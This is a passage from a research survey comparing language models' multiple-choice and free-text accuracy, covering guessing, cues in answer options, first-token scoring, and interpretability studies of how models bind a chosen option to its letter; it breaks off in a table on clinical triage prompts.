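Here $A_{MC}$ is accuracy with options, $A_{FT}$ is accuracy in free text and $k$ is the number of options. $E$ is the multiple-choice score minus the score expected from knowledge plus blind guessing. It is about 0.03 for Chen's average model and at least 0.08 for the best one.

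Raman and colleagues found much larger gaps. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, and the models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before they started reasoning. With four options, guessing can add at most 25 points, and it adds that much only for a model that knows nothing. However, a program graded the free-text answers by checking whether they matched the reference answer or were mathematically equivalent to it. It could easily have marked a correct answer wrong for using different words, so some of the gap is probably due to grading.

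Chandak and colleagues had people with access to web search and calculators grade 800 written answers from four models on each of two benchmarks. Models that graded by comparing each answer with a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Under this grading method, called answer matching, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by over 20% compared with multiple choice, and the best models scored 60%. If the 20% means percentage points, those models scored above 80% with options, but guessing on the questions they couldn't answer would have raised 60% only to 70%, so here too guessing leaves a sizeable part of the gap unexplained.

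### Questions that need their options

Some questions can't be answered properly without their options. "Which of the following is a noble gas?" has several right answers without a list to choose from, and other questions don't make clear how specific the answer should be. Chandak and colleagues asked two annotators which questions in GPQA-Diamond were specific enough and had a unique answer, and kept 126 of the 198. Raman and colleagues removed questions that contained phrases such as "which of the following" or were unfinished sentences, which cut the MMLU-Pro benchmark from 12,032 questions to 7,130.

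Chen does not describe a filter of this kind. If some of the 79 questions were ambiguous without their options, part of the drop reflects that ambiguity rather than a difference in what the models can do.

This also affects Chen's finding that all 18 models failed the same 10 questions when they had to write their answers, but there was no question that they all failed in multiple choice. Chen concludes that the format, not the subject matter, determines whether models all fail together. That may be right, but guessing alone would produce the same pattern. Even if no model knew the answer to a question, the chance of 18 independent guesses all being wrong is $0.75^{18}$, or about 0.6%. Models tend to share misconceptions, though, so their guesses are not really independent. The count of 10 also depends on the grading. It falls to 3 if one judge's approval is enough and rises to 19 if all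 the judges have to approve.

### What the options give away

The options also contain information. A model can work backwards from them, rule some out, or try again if its answer isn't listed. It can also pick the option closest to a wrong result, for example 5 after calculating 4.7. Raman and colleagues found this last behaviour in about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. In another test, they replaced the right answer with "No other option is correct" in some questions. Accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points in most models, which suggests that having the right answer among the options helps a model find it.

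Models can do fairly well even without the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science.

To find out how, the authors read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces. In some, the model relied on shallow cues. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the authors replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly.

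More often, the models used their traces to recall facts about the options, eliminate false statements or try to reconstruct the question. When they tried to guess the question, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they got the answer right and 9% if they got it wrong. The authors could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training. A written trace also doesn't necessarily show how a model reached its answer, though these traces passed some basic checks. For example, GPT-5 could predict the chosen answer from the trace over 90% of the time.

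A high score from the options alone is ambiguous. The model may have reconstructed the question and answered it, using knowledge that would also help in free text, or it may have picked the odd one out without that knowledge. Also, a model that can use a cue in the options might not use it when the question is shown.

Adding more wrong options doesn't reliably remove the cues. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten, using a language model to write the extra ones. The small model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, a larger margin over chance than on MMLU. Without that training, it scored 23%. Raman and colleagues, who did no training, found that most models gained less from the options of MMLU-Pro than from those of MMLU. The two results are compatible, since a classifier trained on thousands of examples can pick up patterns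 that a model without that training would not detect in a single question.

Models can also prefer a particular position or letter, which may raise or lower a multiple-choice score. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on questions about images. They rotated the order of the options to cancel out position preferences, then varied only the labels and punctuation. On one dataset, LLaVA-OV's accuracy changed by nearly 50 points between a format with lowercase letters in brackets and one with capital letters followed by dots. A formatting effect that large can hide any real difference between a model's accuracy when it chooses an option and when it writes its own answer.

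### When the first letter is not the answer

Even when the prompt includes the options, the letter with the highest probability at the decision token can differ from the option the model chooses in its reply. In 2024, *My Answer is C* found that this happened on MMLU at rates from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. That Llama model scored 41.0% by its written choices but only 34.9% by its first-token probabilities. On opinion questions, where refusals added to the problem, the mismatch could exceed 60%. *Look at the Text* then found that written choices were also more stable than first-token choices when the researchers altered the prompt.

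Those models are now old, but newer open models have the same problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, checked how often the most probable first token was a valid answer letter. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, it was 9.5% of the time. Yet when the researchers compared only the probabilities of the answer letters, the model scored 63.1%. So those probabilities carried information about the right answer even when the model was about to write something else.

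The researchers then started the model's reply for it with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". With this opening, the top token was a valid letter 99.3% of the time and the score rose to 68.4%. On three other benchmarks, scores with this method were close to or above those from full written replies. The method worked less well for Phi-4 14B on MMLU, where the share of valid letters rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%.

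Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a more extreme mismatch in models from the Qwen3 family. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In 118 of 120 cases, the most probable first token from Qwen3-4B was an answer letter, because the model started by answering the quoted question. The five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about $10^{-15}$. Rescaling their probabilities to add to 1 still produces a forecast, but across three Qwen3 models these forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would be right (0.49, where 0.5 is chance). Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the score to 0.62.

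The prompt was unusual because it contained two competing instructions, but the failure would be easy to miss in other settings too. Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of all the permitted answers before comparing them, and reading what the model would write. A low total is a warning, but the comparison can still be useful. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" had a combined probability of less than one in ten million in a typical case, yet comparing the two still predicted fairly well whether the model's answer to a trivia question was correct (0.86).

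These studies need access to token probabilities, so they mostly cover small open models. If a model reasons in writing before it gives a letter, the first token of its reply isn't meant to be the answer, so researchers have to extract the letter from the text, which can also introduce errors. Chen first used a program that looked for the first letter in each reply. Its accuracy figure for Llama 4 Maverick, which gives long replies, was off by 26 points, and the average error across all the models was 5 points.

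### Does reasoning close the gap?

It depends on whether the model reasons before or after it sees the options. Raman and colleagues had models reason through the question without the options, then showed them the options and allowed only a single-letter reply. With this setup, multiple-choice accuracy remained a good proxy for free-text accuracy. When the options came first, large models could use them while reasoning, and the gap between the two accuracies widened. Reasoning models generally gained more from the options than other models did.

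The main weakness of this comparison is that most reasoning models cannot answer with a single letter on demand, so they can reason again once the options appear. The researchers could switch off reasoning for the second step only in the Qwen3 models, which gained more from reasoning over the options than any non-reasoning model did.

Reasoning probably makes a model better both at solving the problem and at using the options, so its multiple-choice score mixes the two abilities. Balepur and colleagues compared accuracy with and without reasoning in 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in at least 25 when the model had the full question, but in only 15 when it had the options alone. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, some models were about equally accurate without reasoning whether or not they saw the question. With reasoning, they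 did noticeably better when they saw it.

### Does the ranking of models survive?

Blind guessing does not change the expected ranking of models, just as it does not for people. If the ranking changes when the options are removed, the cause must be something else, such as cues, label preferences, grading errors or chance.

Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models on multiple-choice and free-form answers and found several statistically significant changes in rank. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B dropped considerably on MMLU-Pro when they had to write their answers, while smaller commercial models such as GPT-4o Mini tended to rise. They suggest that companies optimise the commercial models for chat. The choice of grading model made little difference to the rankings.

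Rosenthal and colleagues ranked models by their multiple-choice answers and by their written answers on three sets of image questions. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, and got 0.09, 0.52 and 0.67. Ignoring ties, the two formats put about 55%, 76% and 84% of pairs of models in the same order, where unrelated rankings would average 50%. Agreement was weakest on A-OKVQA, where changing the labels moved LLaVA-OV's score by nearly 50 points, so unstable multiple-choice scores may partly explain the disagreement. But tau was still only 0.52 on HRBench-4K, where the multiple-choice rankings were most stable. The comparison covered only seven models, and the model that graded the written answers came from the same family as some of them.

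The researchers also gave each model its own written answer along with the options. Most models then scored higher than they had on the written answers alone, but their ranking still did not consistently match the ranking based on written answers. The models therefore differed partly in how well they selected an option, even when given their own answer.

### The same answer by different routes

If a model answers most questions correctly in both formats, that is only weak evidence that it works them out in the same way, because any method that works gives the correct answer. For example, a model could solve an equation by algebra in free text and by trying each option in multiple choice.

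An accurate model's results in the two formats would also often agree even if success in one were unrelated to success in the other. With accuracies of 91% and 77%, such a model would be right in both formats on 70% of questions and wrong in both on 2%, for a total agreement of 72%. With accuracies of 66% and 51%, agreement would be about 50%. Researchers should compare the observed agreement with this baseline instead of with zero.

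Shared mistakes are more informative because there are many ways to be wrong. If a model repeatedly writes an unusual wrong answer and then picks the same one from a list, the two answers probably have a common source. But that source might be, for example, a false belief about chemistry, and the model could still use different components to express that belief as an option letter and as a sentence.

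The models' replies give some reason to suspect that they reach answers differently in the two formats. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models wrote longer answers to multiple-choice questions than to open ones. The models typically tried to solve the problem first, and if their result wasn't among the options, they started again or went through the options one at a time. The process may therefore be much the same in both formats until the last step when the question is easy, but on a hard question the model may do a lot of work that it wouldn't do in free text.

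Different answers don't prove that the mechanisms differ, either. The models that could name the colour of corn but picked the wrong letter may have found the colour in the same way both times and failed only at symbol binding.

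## How does a language model arrive at a letter?

To answer a lettered question, a model must read the question, judge the options, choose one, find that option's letter and output it. Researchers have found signs of each step inside language models, though the steps overlap and models do not all perform them in the same way. Only some of the steps could also occur when a model writes free text.

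The corn question lists the options (A) yellow, (B) grey, (C) blue and (D) pink, each on its own line, followed by "Answer: (". A language model's state at any token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. At the letter A, the model has read the question but not the word "yellow", so its state there cannot show that A is right. The word "yellow" and the line break after it are the first places where the state can show this. Once the model has read "pink", it has all the information it needs to choose, but it doesn't have to produce a letter until after the opening bracket, a few tokens later.

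### Working backwards from the letter

The early studies worked backward from the output to the components that had produced it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on MMLU when it had to give a letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers scored the text of the options. The large model scored 68% with letters and 65% with text. The small model apparently had some knowledge that it could not use to choose the right letter.

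The researchers then calculated how much each component of the large model directly raised the right letter above the others. They could do this because every component adds its output to the residual stream:

$$\Delta_f = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}\left[(W_U f)_{\text{right}} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} (W_U f)_k\right]$$

Here $f$ is the component's output, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns states into logits, and RMS measures the size of the model's final state. A component that raises the logits of all four letters equally scores zero. Out of about 5,200 components, 45 (32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward blocks) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. Copying the outputs of these 45 components from one question into a run on another recovered most of the model's accuracy for the copied letter.

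At the end of the prompt, the correct-letter heads attend to the letter of the right option and raise its logit. Each letter comes before its option's text, so the state at the letter cannot contain information about that text, and the information about which letter to attend to must come from elsewhere. Lieberum and colleagues found preliminary evidence that earlier heads, which they call content gatherers, move this information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt.

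They also tried to find out what information the correct-letter heads use. On ordinary questions, three dimensions were enough to describe this information, and the researchers guessed that these stood for "Nth item in a list". Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, which fits that guess. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. So the heads seem to use both an option's place in the list and something specific to the usual letters.

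Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for the same process in smaller open models and found that one to three middle layers selected the answer. In Olmo 7B Instruct, the key layer was 24 out of 32. Swapping the state at the decision token in that layer was enough to change the answer, and a single attention head there was responsible for the effect. The letter's score rose mainly later, at layers 26 and 29. In any one layer, only one to four of the 32 heads noticeably affected the letters' scores, while the feed-forward blocks tended to raise all four scores together. The key layers were largely the same across the colours, HellaSwag and MMLU tasks, though accuracy differed greatly between them.

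When the answer choices were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's internal scores first favoured A to D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to Q, Z, R and X only at layer 29. Layer 29 also mattered most when the researchers changed the labels from letters to numbers but kept the right answer in the same place. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest in a footnote that layer 24 may encode the answer's place in the list and layer 29 the symbol found there.

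### Separating the winning option from the winning letter

Both studies concentrated on the end of the prompt, so they could have missed a decision the model made earlier. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) also examined the options. It tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy and 100 questions about colours. In the colour questions, "this object" replaced the object's name, as in "This object is white. What color is this object?", so that the models could not rely on remembered facts.

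They first trained a probe on the science questions to predict whether an option was correct from the state at the line break after it. The probe improved through the middle layers and still worked well in the late ones. It transferred perfectly to the colour questions from layer 12 onwards in Llama and layer 20 onwards in Qwen. This is an easy test because the correct option in the colour questions is the one that repeats a word from the question, but the probe had not been trained on questions with that shortcut.

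The models also seem to retain information about earlier options. In the colour questions, the states at the letters B, C and D differed according to whether the option just before each letter was right.

A different probe could identify which of the four options the model had selected. It worked in the middle layers when applied to the line break after the last option. At the tokens of "Answer: (", it worked only in later layers, where its accuracy rose sharply.

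In a normal prompt, A is always the first option, so a probe that outputs "A" might be detecting either the letter or the option's position. Wong and colleagues separated these possibilities by shuffling the letters while leaving the texts in the same order. The corn question might then have the options (C) yellow, (A) grey, (D) blue and (B) pink. Yellow is still the first option, but the right letter is now C. They did not retrain the probe, so if it still outputs "A", it is detecting the position, and if it outputs "C", it is detecting the letter.

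At the line break after the last option, the probe's accuracy stayed high in the middle layers when the researchers scored it on places, but dropped sharply in every layer when they scored it on letters. Near the end of the prompt, the probe in late layers was almost perfect on letters but failed on places.

Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option and later bind it to a letter. Their results are good evidence of the order in which the chosen option and its letter become readable, but their next experiments suggest that the models use this information in a more complicated way.

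### Changing the states

The researchers also used activation patching, copying states from a clean run into a corrupt run in which a different letter was right. They measured how far this restored the clean run's answer:

$$F = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Each $\ell$ is the logit of the letter that was right in the clean run. A value of 0 means the copying had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the letter's logit.

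When they copied the part of the state that the four-way probe uses, almost nothing happened at the line break after the last option, or at the word "Answer". The effect rose steeply at the final bracket, where it even exceeded 1. The early record of the winner was therefore readable, but changing it did not change the letter. The models may collect the winner directly from the individual options, in which case the record after the last option would be a by-product. (Wong and colleagues did not test this explanation.)

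The individual options gave a different result when the researchers copied states at the line breaks after the correct option and the option it had swapped with. The two options had swapped either letters or contents between the prompts, so the researchers could match them by content (yellow to yellow) or by letter (A to A). They also compared copying the whole state with copying only the direction that their first probe used to detect a correct option.

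| What they copied | Matched by | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, contents swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, contents swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness direction | content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Correctness direction | letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole state | content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole state | letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The correctness direction had a large effect when values were copied between options with the same letter, and little or no useful effect when they were copied between options with the same content. Wong and colleagues take this to mean that the direction is tied to the letter, but there is a simpler explanation. Yellow is the right answer in both prompts, so its state should point about equally far in the correctness direction both times. Copying that value from yellow to yellow therefore changes very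 little, whatever the direction represents. Copying from A to A can give grey the value that yellow had as the right answer. The model then tends to give grey's letter, as we would expect if the direction marked correctness and the model used it.

When only the letters had changed places, yellow was the first option in both prompts. Copying yellow's whole state from one prompt to the other still brought back the old letter, fully in Llama and by about three-quarters in Qwen. The most likely reason is that the state at the end of each option already includes the letter next to it. If so, the models attach letters to options early and retrieve the winning option's letter late. This is an inference from the table, but it would reconcile these results with the shuffled-letter test, in which the winning letter became readable only near the end.

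Both models are small and were always given the same prompt layout. Wong and colleagues warn that models may use other strategies when prompted for an explanation or for the answer's text.

### Does the model store a place in the list or a mark on the option?

Researchers disagree about how a model keeps track of the option it has chosen until it produces the letter. It might store the option's position ("the first one"), or it might add a signal to the option's representation that attention heads can later detect.

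*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that a model stores the right answer's place among the options. Suppose a second prompt labels its options Q, Z, R and X, and the right answer is the third one, R. If researchers copy the stored place from that prompt into the corn question, the model should answer C, the letter of the third option there. If they copy the stored letter instead, it should answer R. The researchers trained a method to find directions in the model's state that have each of these effects when copied. On ARC-Easy, copying the place produced the predicted answer 88% of the time in Gemma-2 2B and 84% in Llama-3.1 8B, using the best layer for each. Copying the letter did so 94% and 99% of the time.

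So the models contain a usable record of the chosen option's position, separate from its letter. However, a method trained to find a position could succeed even if the model also stored the chosen option in other ways. The hypothesis also doesn't explain how the model works out the position, which could partly involve marks on the options.

Part of the case for marks comes from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model when the Second World War ended and gave it the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. Sparse-autoencoder features for "correct answer" were active on the text of the right option, and a small set of attention heads used these features to attend to it. When the researchers turned the features down on 1945 and up on one of the other dates, the model's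 answer changed, which they take as confirmation of the mechanism. They could not fully trace how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, and they illustrate the mechanism with only this question.

A mark of correctness cannot be the whole explanation, though. If the question is which of four cities lies furthest north, the model has not yet processed the other three cities at the end of the first option, so it lacks the information to determine whether that option is correct. The same problem arises when the question comes after the options. A model that can answer these questions must use some other method.

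The argument shows only that marks alone cannot explain every answer. A model could still use them whenever the question allows it, perhaps alongside another method. Finding that the same attention heads raise the right letter in both orders would not settle whether the model uses marks. Those heads might follow marks in one order and the result of a later comparison in the other, and marks could also act through components that have no direct effect on the letter.

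Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found that putting the question before or after a list changes how the model finds the answer. They gave Llama 70B lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked it to write down the fruit. It was right 99% of the time in either order. When the question came last, a small set of "filter heads" carried a representation of what to look for and matched it against the items. When the question came first, the model mostly checked each item as it read it and stored the result with the item.

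They tested this by replacing the model's states for every item with states for the same words in a neutral text, which removed any stored verdicts. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but was still 96% when it came last. They then arranged the states so that only one item carried a positive verdict, and that item answered neither of the two questions they were using. The model chose that item when the question came first, provided that they also patched the end of the prompt in an early or middle layer. When the question came last, the inserted verdict had almost no effect.

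The two methods also operated together, since the filter heads carried some information about what to look for even when the question came first. These lists had no answer letters, but the experiment shows that one model can switch between marks and a later search depending on when it sees the question. Most multiple-choice prompts put the question first, so marks probably matter in most of them.

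A model could also use both a place and a mark. It could mark yellow as correct while reading it, then use the mark at the end of the prompt to find that option, and represent it as "the first option" until it has retrieved the letter. This would fit the results from Mueller and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues, and Wong and colleagues, but those results come from different models, and no single experiment follows the whole process.

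The meaning of "place" may also vary between models. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, Llama's states at the letters still mostly reflected the order of the list. Qwen's states changed substantially, which suggests that the model mixes an option's place in the list with its letter's place in the alphabet.

Judging an option and choosing it are separate steps. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) found in preliminary work that when prompts led Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose the wrong letter, the "correct answer" feature was usually still more active on the right option.

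### Which steps could also occur in free text?

A model has to read the question and recall the relevant facts in either format, so this part of the process is the most likely to carry over. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) shows what it can look like without answer options, using four models and short factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. For each answer, Rana averaged the model's states over all the questions to which it gave that answer. At one layer in each model, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network, the states at the end of the prompt abruptly became much closer to the average for the answer the model was about to give.

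Rana then shifted the states of wrongly answered questions from the average for the wrong answer to the average for the right one. This corrected at most 1% of the answers when done before that layer, and 83% to 97% when done near the end of the network. In both formats, a decisive piece of information seems to reach the end of the prompt partway through the network. But in Rana's questions it identifies an answer such as Argentina, whereas in multiple choice it may identify only the first option or the letter A. The similar depths therefore don't show that the two events are the same mechanism.

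Multiple-choice prompts require a model to judge options, a step with no direct counterpart in free-form answering. The model may judge them directly, rather than answering as it would in free text and then looking for that answer in the list. Kamath and colleagues found evidence for this in a related task. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to say yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and found attention heads that responded directly to whether "banana" and "yellow" fitted together. They had expected the model to work out the colour first and then compare it with "yellow". The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that the model had done the sum first. A circuit for accepting "yellow" may therefore differ from a circuit for producing it. The accepting circuit could still be active in free text when a model checks a user's claim or its own earlier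 sentence, though this is an inference.

The two processes probably draw on some of the same information. In three of Rana's four models, 52% to 60% of the wrong open answers were near misses, meaning that when the model saw the options listed in four different orders, it chose the right one at least three times. Random guessing would do this about 5% of the time. For these questions, the average state for the right answer was typically the nearest or second nearest to the model's state, even though the model wrote something else. Seeing the options may have helped the model choose between answers it was already close to giving.

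Choosing among options plausibly has a counterpart in free-form behaviour whenever the text contains a set of candidates. A model that recommends one of three hotels mentioned in an email has to select from a list, even if the hotels have no letters. Sen Sharma and colleagues located filter heads while the model wrote out its chosen item, and found that the same heads also worked well when it had to give the item's letter. Both versions listed the candidates, however, so this is evidence about selecting from a list, not about answering open questions. If someone just asks what colour corn is, there is no first option for the model to remember and no option for it to mark.

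Symbol binding in the strict sense is needed only when the prompt uses symbols. Olmo appears to have learned it as a separate skill. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that its accuracy on the lettered colour questions jumped from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while it was still poor at harder multiple-choice tests. But symbol binding may rely on a more general mechanism for remembering which things belong together. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) examined simple sequences of paired items that ended by repeating one of the items. Some heads represented which pair the repeated item belonged to, and heads at a later stage retrieved its partner. A model could use the same kind of lookup to link yellow to A or to remember which character in a story owns a dog. This experiment does not show whether it uses the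 same heads for both.

The last step, raising the score of a letter, is the least likely to carry over. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads depended partly on the usual letters A to D, and even replacing these with random capitals disrupted them. A model that writes "yellow" also has to raise the score of the word's first token, but a head that only copies option letters would not help with that.

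## Are the same internal parts at work in both formats?

To find out whether the same parts of a model produce both a multiple-choice letter and a written answer, a researcher has to give the model the same task in both formats and compare what happens inside it. Two studies from 2026 did this, one with relations between words and the other with medical cases. A third didn't use multiple choice, but compared sums in digits with sums in words. It also tested whether models that reuse the same parts in a new format are more likely to answer correctly.

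### Heads that drive the answer and heads that represent the relation

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied how models represent relations such as "opposite of". They wrote prompts in three formats for each of seven relations (antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural). The first format is open-ended English, with five worked examples, such as "resistant" followed by "susceptible", and then a new word whose pair the model has to supply. The second is the same but in French or Spanish. The third is multiple choice, with three worked examples, each with four options and an answer letter. The researchers ran 50 prompts for every combination of relation and format through two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen 2.5 models (7 and 72 billion).

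They then ranked the attention heads in two ways. The first ranking is by how much a head helps to produce the right answer. Take the prompt "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?" and break the relation by changing the input words, to get "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?". The model now has little reason to answer "Dirty". The researchers ran the broken prompt again, but swapped in one head's average output from intact antonym prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

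$$\mathrm{CIE}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a_h := \bar{a}_h) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the broken prompt, $y$ is the right answer, $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $\bar{a}_h$ is its average output on intact prompts. They averaged this effect over the relations and formats. Summing the outputs of the top-ranked heads gives a function vector, which can make a model carry out the task in a different prompt.

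The second ranking ignores effects on the answer and measures how consistently a head represents a relation. For each head, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity of its outputs for every pair of the 1,050 prompts (1 if the outputs point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles). They also made a table of the same size, with a 1 wherever two prompts share a relation and a 0 elsewhere. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables:

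$$\mathrm{RSA}(h) = \rho(\text{similarity of outputs},\ \text{same relation})$$

An attention head scores highly if its output for antonyms is similar in English, in French and in multiple choice. Summing the outputs of the top-ranked heads gives a concept vector.

In all four models, the two rankings shared no heads in their top five and between 0 and 4 in their top 20. Further down, they overlapped more than chance would predict. In the smaller Qwen model, which has 784 heads, the top-100 lists shared 39 heads, compared with about 13 expected by chance. But most heads have almost no measurable effect on the answer, so a place near the bottom of the causal top 100 doesn't mean much.

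### How the same head can carry a different vector

Function vectors depended heavily on the format. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had an average similarity of 0.90, even though they came from different relations. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. Concept vectors grouped by relation instead, though the format also had a weaker effect on them.

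It would be natural to conclude that the model uses different heads in each format, but that is only partly true. Three heads were among the ten most influential in all three formats, and the outputs of those three heads were themselves nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. This is possible because a head applies fixed weights to a changing input. At the last position of the prompt, its output is

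$$o_h = \sum_j \alpha_j W_h x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the model's state at position $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the share of attention that position receives. Training fixes the matrix $W_h$, but the attention and the states depend on the prompt. A head that mostly takes in earlier answers in an open-ended prompt could take in options, brackets and letters in a multiple-choice one. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) notes that a shared head's role can also change at the other end, if later components respond differently to its output.

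When the researchers listed the options without letters and had the model answer with a word, the function vectors still grouped with those from ordinary multiple choice. So symbol binding, which is matching each option to its letter, is not the whole reason for the difference.

Opiełka and colleagues infer from the near-right angles that these heads hold no representation of the relation that a linear method could find in both formats. That goes further than the numbers allow. Suppose that a function vector of length 1 is the sum of a format part $f$ and a relation part $c$, at right angles to each other, and that the relation parts for different relations are unrelated. Then

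$$\cos(\text{same format, different relation}) = |f|^2 \approx 0.90$$

which leaves only about 0.10 for $|c|^2$. Even if the relation part were exactly the same in both formats, two vectors for the same relation would have a similarity of only about 0.10, which looks nearly perpendicular. The angles show that format dominates the vector, but a small shared part could still be there. Subtracting each format's average vector before the comparison would make such a part easier to see.

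One of the study's control experiments suggests that the formats share an internal part. The researchers worried that patching within one format might favour heads specific to that format, so they also copied heads' average outputs from one format into broken prompts in another. In Llama 3.1 70B, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 when its output came from multiple choice and the broken prompt was open-ended English. That head's output on multiple-choice prompts must therefore contain information about the relation that the model can use in open-ended ones.

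In the opposite direction, from open-ended English to multiple choice, the largest effect was only 0.02. This makes some sense, because a prompt without options can't supply information about which option to choose. It is hard to know how small 0.02 is, though, because the comparison lacks a figure for copying from multiple choice to multiple choice. In each of the six pairs of formats, between one and four of the five most effective heads were among the original top five for function vectors, and none was among the top five for concept vectors.

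### What happens when the vectors steer the model

The researchers also tested whether the vectors could change a model's answer. Their test prompts gave three antonym examples, then two translations from English to French, then a new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors taken from each of the three formats:

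| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 points |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, so the French function vector still produced an opposite, but in French. The multiple-choice function vector mostly made the model write an opening bracket, as if it were about to give an answer letter.

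This seems to conflict with the patching result, in which a multiple-choice output did help with open-ended answers. The strength of the interventions may explain the difference. Patching replaced one head's output at its normal size, while steering in this model added the outputs of five heads at ten times their size, which would amplify the large format part along with the small relation part.

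Concept vectors seem better suited than function vectors to moving between formats, but they generally had smaller effects when the formats matched, and they did very little unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. The researchers suggest that the concept heads might detect a task that the function heads then carry out, or might belong to a backup circuit. "Salty" is also a favourable example, because the researchers used antonyms to choose the strength of the vectors and the number of heads.

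Another problem is that the wrong options in the multiple-choice prompts were random answers from the same set. For the opposite of "hooked", for example, the options were "unhooked", "stale", "sturdy" and "sell". A model can choose "unhooked" because it is the only related word, without working out that the task is about opposites. If models did this, the multiple-choice vectors would contain less about the relation simply because the task required less. Using more plausible wrong options would test this.

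Different heads can matter even when neither prompt contains a list of options. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that describe it, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Of the 20 most influential heads for each style of prompt, seven were shared in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. However, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) selected heads in another way and found that 73% of them, on average, were shared between styles of prompt and produced the same outputs. The measured overlap between two prompts therefore depends on how researchers select the heads.

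### The same patients, with and without letters

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task closer to ordinary use. They gave models 60 messages in which a patient describes a problem and asks how soon to be seen. The free-text prompt contains only the patient's message. The multiple-choice prompt adds a scaffold that lists four options and tells the model to reply with a single letter. The options are to monitor the problem at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). Half of the cases have two acceptable answers.

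Two language models graded the free-text replies, and a reply counted as correct only if both marked it correct. The probe scores in the table run from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with letters | 55.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
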